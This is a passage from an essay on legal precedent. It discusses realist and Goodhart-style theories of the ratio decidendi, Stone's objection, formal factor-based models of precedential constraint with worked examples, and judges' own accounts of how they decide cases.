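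Llewellyn's version of the method has a more serious gap. Leiter retells Llewellyn's study of a series of New York sales cases. Under the rule in these cases, a buyer who rejected a shipment and formally stated his objections lost the right to raise any others. Courts applied the rule even when the buyer may not have known about the other defects, or when the seller couldn't have fixed them anyway. Llewellyn found from the facts that in each of these harsh cases the market price had fallen and the buyer wanted to get out of a bad bargain. He concluded that the judges were using an unrelated rule to make merchants keep their word.

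But a buyer seldom rejects goods after the price has gone up, because he can resell even slightly faulty ones at a profit. Most lawsuits over rejected goods would therefore follow a fall in price, however judges decided them. To support his reading, Llewellyn needed to show that judges excused incomplete objections when the price had held steady and the buyer had an honest complaint. Leiter reports no such comparison. Oliphant's example is better because he had decisions that went both ways.

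The largest study in this tradition came much later, in a 1991 book for which the legal scholar Douglas Laycock reviewed more than 1,400 cases on the rule that a court will not order someone to stop doing wrong if money would compensate the victim. He concluded that judges constantly recite the rule but do not apply it, and that they always have some other reason when they refuse such an order. Leiter Reports presents Laycock as Oliphant's successor because he too went on to restate the rules to fit the decisions. The number of cases makes it hard to suspect him of picking convenient ones, but he judged the real reason for each decision himself, already knowing the outcome. Later researchers tried to avoid this problem by coding the facts first and predicting outcomes from them statistically.

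### Moore's banks

Underhill Moore wanted to rely on measurement instead of a sensitive reader. In a series of articles in the *Yale Law Journal* around 1930, he and his co-authors applied what he called the institutional method to commercial banking. He used "institution" to mean behavior that "frequently, repeatedly, usually occurs", such as the way banks in a given place normally handle checks. In Leiter's description, the researcher establishes the normal behavior, measures how far the bank in each lawsuit departed from it, and looks for the degree of departure at which courts begin to decide against the bank.

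Suppose banks in a county nearly always give a borrower three days' notice before they take a loan repayment out of his checking account. One bank gives two days' notice, another gives one day, and a third gives none, and in each case a check bounces and the borrower sues. Moore would place the three banks on a scale by how far they departed from the usual practice. If the courts excused the first and held the other two liable, he would predict that the next bank to give only a day's notice will lose. This works because notice is naturally measured in days. A bank that gave no notice is harder to compare with one that gave full notice but took the wrong amount, and any formula that covers both requires a judgment about which departure is larger.

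Moore also drew a more radical conclusion about precedent than any of Oliphant's. In a 1931 article with Gilbert Sussman, he wrote that there is only a "semblance of causal relation between future and past decisions". In his view, both past and future decisions depend on a third variable, the institutions of the place where the court sits. If a judge in 1910 and another in 1930 both rule against banks that gave no notice, the later judge may not be following the earlier one. The same local custom may have led to both rulings, in which case the later judge would have ruled the same way even if nobody had reported the 1910 case.

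The banking studies could have tested this causal hypothesis clearly. Two counties under the same state supreme court have the same binding precedents. If banks in one county give notice and banks in the other do not, the decisions should differ on Moore's view, whereas a judge who follows precedent should reach the same decision in both. But a researcher would also have to check whether precedent had influenced the custom. The banks' lawyers read the 1910 decision. If the other banks began to give notice because one of them had lost a lawsuit, the precedent partly caused the custom that the 1930 judge enforced, and the earlier decision would have affected the later one through Moore's third variable.

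Moore later studied drivers instead of judges, spending years recording how people parked in New Haven. Leiter Reports is scathing about this work, which it says found that drivers take a while to notice a change in the parking rules and that tickets help. The method deserves more credit, because Moore could watch the same street before and after a rule changed, a comparison that nobody can make with a published line of cases. But the parking studies have no direct bearing on precedent, because their subjects were drivers rather than judges.

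### Goodhart's method

While Oliphant and Moore asked what courts do, Arthur Goodhart, an American who made his career in England, asked which part of a past decision a later court has to follow. He answered in "Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case" (*Yale Law Journal*, 1930). Lücke (1989) gives the fullest defense of Goodhart's answer considered here, in the *Bond Law Review* article *Ratio Decidendi*, although he changes it a good deal.

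Goodhart, like the realists, was dissatisfied with what Lücke calls the classical theory, in which the holding is the rule that the judge announced as the basis of the decision. Judges often announce rules that are too wide or too narrow, and courts later correct them. Appeal judges may agree on the result but give incompatible reasons. Sometimes they give no reasons. The judgment in *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864) was a single sentence ordering judgment for the defendants, and lawyers have debated its effect as a precedent ever since. In 1901 Lord Halsbury had confirmed the old maxim that general statements in a judgment must be read in light of the particular facts.

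Goodhart concluded that a case's holding must depend largely on its facts. In his method, a later lawyer finds the holding by combining the facts the deciding judge treated as material with the outcome the judge based on them. The judge may treat a fact as immaterial expressly or by implication, and Goodhart presumed that some facts, such as the date, are immaterial unless the judge indicates otherwise. The lawyer relies on the facts the judge accepted, whether or not they are true.

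Goodhart illustrated this with *Hambrook v. Stokes* (1925). A careless driver caused an accident that endangered a child, and the child's mother saw it and died of shock. Her husband recovered damages. In Goodhart's view, the judge creates law "by his choice of the material facts," so whether the decision also covers a stranger who dies of shock at the same sight depends on how the judges treated the mother's relationship to the child. If they treated it as immaterial, the stranger's family can recover too.

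Goodhart and Oliphant both looked past the announced rule to the facts, but they disagreed about whose view of the facts counts. Goodhart relied on the judge's selection and could apply his method to a single case. Oliphant distrusted that selection and needed a group of cases to see past it. Suppose a judge refuses to enforce an employee's promise and remarks that she would say the same of anyone who made it. Goodhart would leave employment out of the holding because the judge had declared it immaterial. Oliphant would expect the same judge to enforce the next promise by the seller of a business, despite her remark. Both could be right about this case, because Goodhart's method identifies what a later judge can justify, while Oliphant's helps a lawyer predict what the judge will probably do.

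Goodhart also disagrees with Llewellyn's strict reader. The judges in the bicycle case spoke of any business that takes charge of a customer's property, so they arguably treated the repair shop's fee as immaterial. If they did, then for Goodhart the holding covers the coat in the free cloakroom. A strict reader would answer that the shop did charge a fee, so the judges had no power to decide about free services. Goodhart let the court that made a precedent fix its scope, while the strict reading gives much of that power to later courts.

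### Stone and the snail

The best-known objection to Goodhart came from Julius Stone, a legal philosopher who worked in Australia. It appeared in the *Modern Law Review* in 1959, at the end of a debate in that journal about Goodhart's method. Earlier in the debate, in *The Ratio Decidendi of a Case*, Simpson (1958) replied to a complaint by J. L. Montrose, a law professor in Belfast, that he confused two meanings of "ratio decidendi", the Latin term for a holding. The term can mean the rule that the judge stated or the rule that binds later courts. Montrose had also noticed that "the facts of the case" is ambiguous, since it may refer to a particular snail in a particular bottle or to a class of things that includes them.

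The snail comes from *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the British counterpart of *MacPherson*. May Donoghue said she fell ill in 1928 after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a dead snail. A friend had bought the drink for her in a café, so she had no contract with anyone, and she sued the manufacturer. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer could owe a duty of care to somebody in her position, and sent the case back to Scotland for trial. One of the parties died before the trial, so no court decided whether the bottle had contained a snail.

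Stone pointed out that a later judge who wants to extract a rule from such a case must decide whether to keep each fact and how generally to describe it. The table lists nine of the alleged facts, with three descriptions of each.

| Fact | Narrow description | Wider | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the harm | Dead snail | Harmful foreign body | Anything harmful |
| What it was in | Opaque bottle of ginger beer | Sealed container of food or drink | Any article for human use |
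| Defendant | Maker of soft drinks | Any manufacturer | Anyone who works on the article |
| Defendant's fault | Letting snails into bottles | Careless bottling | Any carelessness |
| Who sold it on | A café | Any retailer | Any middleman |
| Claimant | Scottish woman | Any adult | Any human being |
| How she came by it | A friend's treat | A gift from any buyer | Any way that involves no contract with the maker |
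| Chance of inspection | The dark glass hid the snail | Nobody could practicably check | Nobody did check |
| Injury | Stomach illness | Any bodily injury | Any loss |

If a judge may keep or drop each of the nine facts, there are 2⁹ combinations, or 512. One of them drops every fact, which leaves 511 possible rules. If the judge may also choose among the three descriptions of each fact she keeps, she has four options for each fact. That gives 4⁹ − 1 possible rules, or 262,143, and Donoghue wins under all of them.

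Many of the 511 rules are silly. One keeps only the sixth fact and would let any Scottish woman recover from any defendant for any reason. But the objection doesn't depend on the number of rules. Suppose the next claimant's case matches Donoghue's in eight respects and differs in the ninth. The 255 rules that don't mention the ninth fact cover her, and the 256 that do mention it exclude her. A dozen sensible rules that divided the same way would leave the judge with the same choice.

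Goodhart would have to answer that the judge in the first case made the choice when she selected the material facts. Later judges may learn from her selection that they should keep the container and drop the nationality, but they usually can't learn whether "container" means a bottle of ginger beer or any article for human use. Stone concluded that a precedent strictly binds only when the later case matches it in every respect, which hardly ever happens. In all other cases, the later court has to decide for itself whether the similarities matter more than the differences. He called this freedom "leeways of choice" and approved of it because it lets the law adapt.

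In *The Dynamic Model of the Judicial Process and the Ratio Decidendi* (1964), Samek sided with Stone and also argued that generalizations have no fixed order. The table may give the opposite impression, because its columns arrange the descriptions of each fact in a definite number of steps. For Samek, which description is wider depends on the classifier's purpose. "Harmful matter" looks wider than "dead snails", but most snails are harmless, so a customs officer enforcing a ban on all snails would stop cargoes that a ban on harmful matter would let through.

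### Replies on Goodhart's behalf

According to Lücke, Goodhart ignored the point about classes of facts when he replied to Montrose in 1959, and Simpson's attempt to deny the distinction was inconclusive.

David Derham proposed in 1963 to look for the binding element of a case in the court's answers to the particular questions that the parties put to it. Some of these answers bind lower courts without anybody having to generalize from facts. For example, the House of Lords had held that the National Anti-Vivisection Society was not a charity for income tax purposes, and a lower court asked the same question would just give the same answer. Samek replies that most answers are vaguer than this. The Lords also held that a wife cannot recover damages for losing her husband's companionship when somebody carelessly injures him, and courts still have to work out what counts as companionship in this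 sense.

Samek admits that the ruling about the society is perfectly determinate, but he considers such rulings unimportant because only "foolish or ill-advised parties" would challenge them. He concedes more than he seems to realize, since a precedent that keeps disputes out of court still has an effect.

Lücke answers Stone more directly. He accepts that Stone's argument is unanswerable if a precedent works like a statute, so that a judge must extract a rule about classes of facts and deduce the result from it. But judges often compare the actual facts of the old and new cases without extracting a rule, and ask whether the claim in the new case is at least as strong as in the old one. If it is, they are bound to reach the same result.

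*Hambrook* shows how this works. Suppose a court had first allowed a claim for a stranger who died of shock at the sight of a child in danger, and a mother's case came next. Her case differs from the precedent, but the difference strengthens her family's claim, so a judge who used it to distinguish the precedent would be defying the higher court. In fact, the mother's case came first. The stranger's claim is weaker, so the precedent does not strictly bind.

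If Lücke is right, Stone was wrong to think that a precedent binds only when the facts match in every respect. Some differences are neutral, such as a claimant not sharing Donoghue's nationality, and others strengthen the claim. Stone also counts perverse rules, such as one that lets strangers recover but excludes mothers. These are logically possible, but no one who understands why the stranger recovered could adopt them.

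This requires Lücke to give up a good part of Goodhart's theory. Goodhart thought that the judges in *Hambrook* could have extended the law to strangers by declaring the family tie immaterial. Lücke says that no judge has this power, since a judge who makes law for weaker cases than the one before her is legislating. He distinguishes two meanings of "material". A fact may be material because it helps to justify the decision, or because it belongs in the best general rule for the future. In his view, only facts that are material in the first sense determine what is binding. In an 1867 case, Justice Willes held an employer liable for a fraud that an employee had committed to benefit the employer, and he included the benefit in his statement of the rule. In 1912 the House of Lords removed the benefit from the rule and held an employer liable for a fraud that an employee had committed for himself.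 Lücke defends Willes because the benefit to the employer made the case for liability stronger.

On this account precedents bind, but only narrowly. The free cloakroom is a weaker case than the repair shop that charged, so the diner with the stolen coat can't rely on the bicycle decision as binding, however broadly the judges worded it. Cardozo's rule in *MacPherson* would strictly bind later New York judges only for products at least as dangerous as a car with a rotten wheel. This is close to Llewellyn's strict reading, except that a precedent can't be narrowed so far that it excludes equally strong cases. The account also depends on agreement about whether each difference makes a claim stronger or weaker. Everyone agrees that a mother's shock is the stronger case. It is less clear what to do with a diner who paid for the cloakroom but lost his wallet along with his coat after ignoring the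 attendant's advice to keep the wallet with him. His claim for the wallet is weaker than the bicycle owner's in one respect and stronger in none. If the restaurant had also promised that the cloakroom was always guarded, his claim would be stronger in one respect and weaker in another, and Lücke's test would not settle whether the precedent binds.

### Do situation types escape the objection?

Oliphant's categories seem to have the same weakness as Goodhart's, because "the seller of a business who promises not to compete" is itself a description at one level of generality. A judge could narrow it to sellers of shops whose customers come for the owner, or widen it to anyone who accepts money to stay out of a trade. A retiring partner fits both of Oliphant's types, since he gives up a share of a business and also stops working there. Taft listed retiring partners separately. But if lawyers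 create a new type for every awkward case, each type will eventually cover only one case and be useless for predicting others.

One advantage of Oliphant's approach is that he worked with groups of decisions. Suppose a single rule has to explain every outcome in the example with nine facts. A second claimant wins with only five of the nine facts. This eliminates every rule that requires any of the other four and leaves 31 of the 511. A third claimant has three of those five facts and loses, which eliminates the seven rules built only from his three facts and leaves 24. The two additional decisions have removed about 95 percent of the possibilities. This result depends partly on the assumption of a single rule, and a court can always say that the second claimant won under a different one. Judges can also still choose the level at which they describe the facts. Even so, a line of cases does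 much more than a single case to limit what a later judge can plausibly say.

Oliphant's program can survive the rest of Stone's objection as a method of prediction. Stone counted the descriptions that logic allows, whereas Oliphant wanted to know which groupings judges actually respond to, and people often classify in the same way when logic would let them differ. If a banker, a broker and a commercial judge would all recognize the same transaction as the sale of a business, a lawyer can predict the decision even though thousands of other descriptions are available. But a judge who puts a new case into the less usual type has not necessarily made a legal mistake, so the types do not tell her what the precedent requires.

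The claim that people classify cases the same way needs evidence, and Oliphant's sorting can't provide it, since he knew the outcomes before he chose the categories. A fairer test would be to give lawyers the facts of old cases without the results, ask them to group the cases, and check whether cases in the same group had the same outcome.

### What reasons add to facts

Stone's count treats *Donoghue* as a list of facts and a result, and leaves out the Lords' reasons. Lord Atkin, in the majority, reasoned that a manufacturer must take care not to injure the consumer if it sends out goods that are meant to reach the consumer as they left the factory, with no reasonable chance for anyone to examine them on the way. Someone who accepts this reason can make most of the choices in the table. The dark glass matters because it prevented inspection, so a sealed tin would have the same effect. The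 café could have been any middleman, and the claimant's nationality is irrelevant.

The court's stated reason also connects cases that share few surface facts. In 1935 the Privy Council, which heard appeals from Australia, applied *Donoghue* to the case of a man who had caught a skin disease from chemicals left in his woolen underwear. A reader who knew only the facts and outcome of *Donoghue*, which concerned ginger beer, would hardly have grouped it with a case about underwear. Oliphant's method might eventually have grouped them, but only after courts had decided enough cases about defective goods to reveal the class.

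Reasons can also be stated at different levels of generality. In the same opinion, Lord Atkin stated a much wider principle, that people must take reasonable care to avoid injuring anyone they can foresee their conduct might harm. Courts have disputed its reach for decades. The judges split three to two, and the others in the majority wrote their own opinions, so a later court could choose among several explanations. Under Lord Halsbury's maxim, that court could also limit any of them to the facts of the case. Reasons therefore reduce Stone's leeways without eliminating them. Formal models can examine the size of this reduction exactly by comparing precedents that contain only results with precedents that include reasons.

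Oliphant would have objected that the reasons in an opinion may have had nothing to do with the decision. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to explain why Donoghue won, but it matters less for what a later judge can justify. If Lord Atkin had decided that she deserved to win and found his reason afterwards, a trial judge in the next case would still have to deal with the reason Atkin published.

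## Formal models of how much a past case can settle

Stone counted the rules that a judge could draw from one precedent. Counting the later cases in which a precedent leaves only one justifiable outcome measures justificatory constraint more directly. Horty (2025), a philosopher at the University of Maryland, developed the models that most of this work uses. These models describe a case by its factors, the side that won, and the court's reason, which must consist of factors that favor the winner.

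### Three models

Horty's result model leaves out the court's reason. A precedent controls a later case only if the later case is at least as strong for the side that won, meaning that it has every factor that favored the winner in the precedent and no factor for the loser that the precedent lacked. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, connects this model with Goodhart, who also took the binding part of a case to be its material facts and outcome.

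In the reason model, the court's stated reason matters too. By deciding for one side, the court ranks that reason above all the factors on the other side, singly or together, and later courts may not reverse the ranking. A later court can still decide the other way if it relies on at least one opposing factor that the precedent lacked, because no court has ranked that factor yet.

Let R be the stated reason, D the loser's factors in the precedent, and D′ the same side's factors in a new case. The precedent controls the new case if R is present in the new case and D′ ⊆ D, meaning every factor in D′ is also in D. Replacing R with all the factors that favored the winner gives the result model, which is why *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats it as a special kind of reason model.

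Mullins illustrates the reason model with an airline that refuses to carry a passenger's crocodile. The court finds no discrimination because the animal is a safety or hygiene risk, even though it is leashed or caged. The next passenger brings a leashed assistance dog, which is also a risk. The court has already ranked the leash below the risk, so it can't rely on the leash to decide for her, but it can rely on the dog being an assistance animal.

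The strict rule model, which the American legal philosopher Larry Alexander defends, treats a precedent's stated reason as a rule without exceptions. A judge who cannot or will not overrule the precedent must apply the rule to every case it covers, however bad the result, so the passenger with the assistance dog would lose.

### One precedent and 64 possible cases

An invented example, which does not come from the literature on these models, shows how far apart they are. Suppose that six factors matter when a business loses a customer's property. Three favor the customer, who is the plaintiff:

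- p1: the business was careless
- p2: it charged for its service
- p3: it had promised to guard the property

Three favor the business, which is the defendant:

- d1: a sign disclaimed responsibility
- d2: the customer ignored advice to keep the item with her
- d3: the customer signed a waiver

Each of the six factors may be present or absent, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible cases. The bicycle case had p1, p2 and d1, and the court ruled for the customer, giving p1 as its reason. The table shows which factors a later case must have or lack for this precedent to guarantee that the customer wins.

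| Model | p1 | p2 | p3 | d1 | d2 | d3 | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | present | present | either | either | absent | absent | 2² = 4 |
| Reason | present | either | either | either | absent | absent | 2³ = 8 |
| Strict rule "p1 wins" | present | either | either | either | either | either | 2⁵ = 32 |

Under the result model, the precedent controls a later case only if that case also involves a fee, because the fee helped make the bicycle owner's case strong. The reason model does not require a fee, because the judges relied on carelessness alone. Neither model requires a sign, since a customer who wins despite a sign would have had a stronger case without one. But ignored advice or a waiver would give the business a new argument, so the precedent does not control cases that include either.

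Now suppose a second customer wins on reason p1 although she ignored the business's advice. Her case has p1, p3 and d2. In the reason model, carelessness already outranked the sign, and it now outranks ignored advice too. This settles four more cases, those with p1 and d2 but neither d1 nor d3, because p2 and p3 can each be present or absent. The total rises from 8 to 12.

The total excludes cases with both a sign and ignored advice, because each court ranked carelessness above only one of these factors and neither had to decide whether it outweighs both together. If the second business had also put up a sign, the total would have been 16, because p2, p3, d1 and d2 could all vary. If a customer had won on reason p1 against all three of the business's factors, that one decision would have settled 32 cases, as many as the strict rule. So in the reason model a precedent constrains later judges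 more when the losing side had a strong case.

### What the counts show

If one accepts the result model's test, its four cases are enough to refute the no-constraint claim, understood as a claim about justification. The test is much like Lücke's. It is hard to reject, because a judge who ruled against a customer with an equally strong case would be ignoring the bicycle decision entirely.

But much of the realists' skepticism holds up in these models. The holding as worded covers all 32 cases of carelessness, and the reason model lets a judge distinguish 24 of them. Of the eight settled cases, four contain nothing in the business's favor, so a judge wouldn't need a precedent to decide them. The bicycle decision settles the other four by establishing that carelessness outweighs a sign.

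These proportions are a poor guide to how often precedent settles actual disputes, because the 64 combinations are not equally common. The bicycle decision may settle nearly every dispute about a carelessly lost bicycle if every repair shop in the state hangs up the same sign and none uses waivers, but it will settle very few if most shops start using waivers. Llewellyn's claim about doubtful appeals could be true in either situation.

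The counts also assume that the precedents are consistent with one another. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) starts with inconsistent decisions. In its example, a plaintiff wins one case, and another plaintiff then loses although she has more factors in her favor and fewer against her. A third case can then resemble both precedents so that one requires a win for the plaintiff and the other a win for the defendant, and the factors alone cannot settle it. The paper extends the result model with the date of each decision and the rank of each court, along with exceptions for overruled decisions and decisions made in ignorance of binding authority.

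This extension matters for the indeterminacy claim because some of the conflicts Llewellyn pointed to between authorities disappear once a lawyer checks which court is higher and whether each decision is still good law. Those checks did not help the New York judges in *MacPherson*, because they disagreed about decisions of their own court that nobody had overruled.

### Who decides what counts as a factor?

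In Horty's two models, a judge need not follow the bicycle precedent if the new case includes any new factor in the business's favor. Suppose a later judge thinks it matters that the customer did not mention that her property was unusually valuable. Adding this factor, d4, doubles the number of possible cases to 128. In the reason model, the precedent still settles only eight cases, none of which include d4, so its share falls from an eighth to a sixteenth. Every further factor for the business halves the share again. A new factor for the customer leaves the share unchanged because it doubles both the number of settled cases and the total.

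How much a precedent constrains a judge therefore depends on who draws up the list. If the list is fixed in advance, she must follow the bicycle decision in eight cases out of 64. If she can add to it while deciding the new case, she can avoid following the decision whenever she finds a difference that helps the business. Horty's definitions do not specify which differences she may add. Mullins points out that the models take the facts of the precedent and the court's reason as given, and leave out disputes about either.

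A formal model cannot supply the guidance on relevant similarities that Leiter finds missing from the law, because its author has to choose the factors before calculating anything. The models do show how much the result depends on that choice. They also show that a skeptic who wants to defend the claim that precedent does not constrain judges has to say that judges may add factors without limit, though no lawyer would accept the color of the bicycle as a factor.

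A fixed list of factors can still leave a judge plenty of room if it is long. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) discusses a list of 26 factors, which gives 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible cases. With so many combinations, it is "all too easy" in the result model to avoid a precedent by pointing to a factor the precedent lacked, and the reason model only partly solves this problem. The paper recommends comparing cases one issue at a time. An issue with only two factors has four possible combinations, and the paper estimates that fewer than 150 precedents would settle every combination on every issue, even in the result model.

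Dividing a case into issues helps by preventing irrelevant comparisons. If the six factors in the invented example belonged to two separate issues with three factors each, courts would have 8 + 8 = 16 combinations to settle instead of 64. A judge could no longer use a waiver to distinguish a precedent about whether the business had been careless. But somebody has to assign the factors to issues, and a judge who can move the waiver from one issue to another regains some of her freedom.

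Facts that come in degrees cause a further difficulty. Horty reports in *Modifying the reason model* that when he extended the reason model to such facts in the most natural way, it unexpectedly collapsed into the result model. For example, if the repair shop in the bicycle case left its door unlocked for ten hours and the next shop did so for nine, the second shop can cite "no more than nine hours" as a factor in its favor that the precedent lacked. Even if the judges in the first case said that one hour would have been enough for carelessness, this no longer helps the customer. Since time, price, speed and distance all come in degrees, a model that ignores such facts will overstate how much the courts' stated reasons add. Horty revised the model to avoid the collapse.

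### Does the power to distinguish leave any constraint?

Alexander thinks these attempts to combine constraint with a power to distinguish cannot work. Alexander (2011) compares three models of precedent in *Precedential Constraint, its Scope and Strength* and concludes that only one is both constraining and coherent. He has long argued that the strict rule model meets both conditions.

His objection rests mainly on his reply to Raz that a lawyer can always find some difference between two cases. A judge who dislikes the result a precedent points to can call the difference important and narrow the old rule to exclude the new case. The narrowed rule must still produce the same outcome in the old case, but this hardly restricts her, because the old case did not contain the fact she is relying on. So she will follow the precedent only when she would have reached the same result without it.

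The objection is stronger when the judge thinks the precedent was wrong. Suppose she believes that the sign should have been enough to protect the repair shop, without a waiver or anything else. To decide whether a waiver would make enough of a difference, she has to weigh it against a decision she considers a mistake. Alexander argues that such comparisons are not generally possible.

Some rule theorists have tried to restrict distinguishing without abolishing it. Raz suggested that the later court may make only those changes that the earlier court would have made, and Schauer proposed a presumption against distinguishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which describes both proposals, objects that courts accept neither limit. They often introduce distinctions without asking what the earlier judges would have thought, and they do not usually treat distinguishing as needing a special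 excuse.

In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argues that courts are better understood as building a shared ranking of reasons than as making rules and then modifying them. On this view, a judge who distinguishes a precedent adds to the ranking without changing what is already in it.

The invented example shows what this involves. After the bicycle decision, a customer whose case has p1, p2, d1 and d3 sues another careless repair shop, and the judge decides for the shop because of the waiver. Her decision is consistent with the bicycle case, which did not rank waivers. But it ranks a waiver above carelessness and a fee, even in combination. From now on the business must win whenever there is a waiver and no promise to guard the property. The other four factors can vary, so her decision settles 2⁴ = 16 cases, in addition to the eight that the bicycle decision settles for customers.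 By distinguishing one precedent, she has tripled the number of cases in which later judges have no choice. (If she sits in a trial court, her decision may not bind anyone else, but the same calculation applies to an appellate court.)

This is a good answer to the claim that distinguishing destroys precedent. It's less convincing against Alexander's main complaint, because it shows that distinguishing has consequences for later judges, while he asks what constrains the judge who is distinguishing now. In Horty's model, that judge needs a new factor, and she will probably find one if the list of factors is open.

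The legal philosopher Grant Lamond, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on precedent, addresses that complaint more directly. He thinks that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat it as correct. A judge who dislikes the bicycle decision therefore has to ask whether the new fact makes the argument against the customer stronger than it was on the old facts alone, not whether the shop in the new case ought to win. A waiver does make it stronger, because the customer agreed to bear the risk, but leaving a coat instead of a bicycle doesn't, because nothing about coats weakens the customer's claim. A judge who distinguished the case on that basis would be implying that the bicycle case was wrong.

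Unlike Horty's definitions, Lamond's test thus limits which differences count. It also makes sense to a judge who disagrees with the precedent, since people can often say whether a new fact strengthens an argument they have had to reject. But the test depends on the comparisons Alexander doubts, and two honest judges may make them differently. For example, a judge who thinks the business would have taken more care if it had known the property's value will find that the undisclosed value helps the business, while another judge will say that a careless business should pay either way. Precedent still limits both judges, but it doesn't settle which of them is right.

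The strict rule model has drawbacks too. Alexander and his co-author Emily Sherwin accept that it leaves no room for distinguishing, and they consider this a small sacrifice for a model in which precedent really binds. Yet lower courts routinely distinguish higher courts' decisions. A strict rule that careless businesses must pay would also force a trial judge to decide for a customer who had signed a waiver, since the remark about waivers in the bicycle case was only a dictum. Alexander could reply that the judges should have written a waiver exception into their rule, but judges cannot list every exception in advance, as Hart's example of a toy car in the park illustrates.

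The strict rule model also leaves discretion to courts that can overrule themselves. Alexander and Sherwin discuss horizontal precedent in *Los jueces como creadores de reglas*, the Spanish version of an essay on judges as rule makers, and note that a hierarchy of courts gives additional reasons for following precedent. Alexander concedes in his 2011 essay that there is no algorithm for when a court should overrule its own precedents. Under the strict rule model, a highest court would have to apply the bicycle rule to all 32 cases or overrule it, and that choice would be as open as the choice to distinguish. Rigoni (2014) argues more broadly in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy* that the rule theorists' objections to their rivals apply at least as well to rules. A judge who wants to avoid a strict rule about carelessness can also decide that what the shop did was not careless.

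### Narrowing the reason instead of adding a factor

The diner who lost his coat from the free cloakroom has only p1 in his favor, and the restaurant has none of the listed factors. The result model leaves the case open because he paid no fee, but under the reason model he must win. Yet the trial judge who required a fee met both of the encyclopedia's formal limits on distinguishing. She pointed out that the bicycle case had a fee and the coat case did not, and she did not rely on anything new.

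Mullins calls this move restrictive reinterpretation. The later court replaces the earlier court's reason with a more demanding one, here carelessness together with a fee. He cites Llewellyn's account of the strict reading as an early description of the practice, and gives an example from the House of Lords. An old doctrine protected employers from liability when one employee injured another. The Lords avoided applying it by reading the earlier cases as limited to employees engaged in the same enterprise or activity.

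In the invented example, adding the fee to the court's reason cuts the number of settled cases from eight to four, the same as in the result model. Mullins proves that, in general, if courts may narrow the reason in every precedent as far as the facts allow, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model. The reasons that courts give then add no formal constraint, which strongly supports skepticism about judicial opinions.

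But the number cannot fall below four. A court that reinterprets the bicycle case can't change who won, and it can't say the decision depended on a promise to guard the property, because the repair shop made no such promise. Overruling the case would reduce the number to zero. Mullins therefore describes reinterpretation as a constrained form of overruling. Llewellyn equated extreme narrowing with overruling, but that does not apply here, because a list of factors contains only features that lawyers already regard as relevant, so a judge who uses it cannot narrow a precedent to redheaded drivers.

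One could avoid the problem by treating the absence of a fee as a factor in the restaurant's favor. The judge would then be distinguishing the bicycle case in the ordinary way, by citing a new opposing factor. Mullins accepts that this works in simple cases but doubts that it always does. A company accused of stealing trade secrets has a weaker case if it bribed one of its rival's employees, but the fact that it bribed nobody does not count in its favor. Sometimes, too, the court doesn't know whether there was a fee, and it would be odd to treat missing evidence of one as proof that there was none.

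The theorists disagree about whether the judge in the coat case may do this. Horty regards it as implied overruling, which would put it beyond a trial judge's power. Lamond treats it as a common way of distinguishing, and says that for most purposes it doesn't matter whether it is called distinguishing or reinterpretation. Mullins agrees with Horty that the two are different, because distinguishing adds to the ranking of reasons, while reinterpretation removes part of it and so takes away some of the earlier court's authority. He thinks a later court can reinterpret a precedent only if the legal system has given it that power. He also reports the American scholar Richard Re's view that courts may narrow a precedent only when it is ambiguous. That condition may exclude very little, because judges rarely state their holdings clearly.

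Mullins suggests that the real difference between the two models is informal and lies in how later courts have treated a precedent. He does not try to prevent the collapse by changing the definitions. The second customer in the invented example shows how this could work. Her case and the bicycle case each require the diner to win, so a judge who wants to decide for the restaurant has to reinterpret both. The judge must say that the bicycle case depended on carelessness and a fee, and that the second customer's case depended on carelessness and a promise. The definitions allow this, and the number of settled cases falls from 12 to 7. But both courts said that they were relying on carelessness, the only factor in the customers' favor that the two cases share. With each new decision on the same ground, other lawyers will find the judge's reading harder to believe.

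## What judges have said about how they decide

A formal model can show that a precedent leaves a judge free to choose, but not how she chooses. To learn that, the realists turned to the few judges who had described it. In *Are Judges Human?*, Frank (1931) considered judges' occasional remarks off the bench almost the only source of information, because judges write their opinions to fit the official theory of precedent.

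### Kent and Hutcheson

James Kent was chancellor of New York, the judge of the state's court of equity, from 1814 to 1823. In an 1828 letter about his career, he wrote that he began each case by summarizing the pleadings and depositions until he had mastered the facts. By then he saw where justice lay, and "the moral sense decided the cause half the time". He searched his law books only afterwards. A technical rule might occasionally hinder him, but he nearly always found principles that suited his view of the case.

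The letter shows less about precedent than the realists supposed, because Kent had hardly any precedents to follow. In nine years nobody cited to him a single decision by either of his predecessors, and he felt free to adopt whatever English chancery powers he thought suitable. A judge with that much choice will usually find a principle he likes. The clause about the technical rule, which is missing from the letter as Leiter quotes it from Frank's book, suggests that rules sometimes obstructed Kent even in a court where he had unusual freedom. He does not say whether he gave way to them.

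Kent had earlier sat with other judges on the state's supreme court, where he used legal authorities to change their minds. In 1799 his colleagues all assumed that foreign judgments were only provisional evidence. He read them an opinion arguing that such judgments were conclusive, and they gave in. He also relied on French and Roman law, which most of them did not know. So Kent believed that legal authorities affected other judges' votes, whatever role they played in his own. This resembles Llewellyn's picture of the unskillful judge whom precedent binds, except that these authorities were not formally binding.

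The best-known confession by a judge about how he decided cases is *The Judgment Intuitive* (Hutcheson, 1929). Joseph Hutcheson, then a federal trial judge in Texas, wrote that he decided plain cases more or less by rule of thumb. In a difficult case, he studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch, a flash of understanding that connected the question to a decision. He distinguished the decision from what he called the "apologia", the opinion that explains or excuses it. He insisted that other judges worked the same way, and repeated a story about an admired American judge who said people would stone him in the street if they knew he waited until he "felt" one way or the other.

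Hutcheson's examples mostly concern questions that precedent could not have answered. In cases about collisions at sea, he had to determine what had happened. Each crew swore that the other ship was at fault, so he replayed the accident in his mind until he found a version that worked. In a patent case, he had to decide whether a device was a true invention or just a mechanical improvement, and he thought no objective test for this was reliable. He waited for his hunch, decided that the device was an invention, and wrote an opinion that both sides accepted. Neither example shows what he did when a clear precedent conflicted with his hunch.

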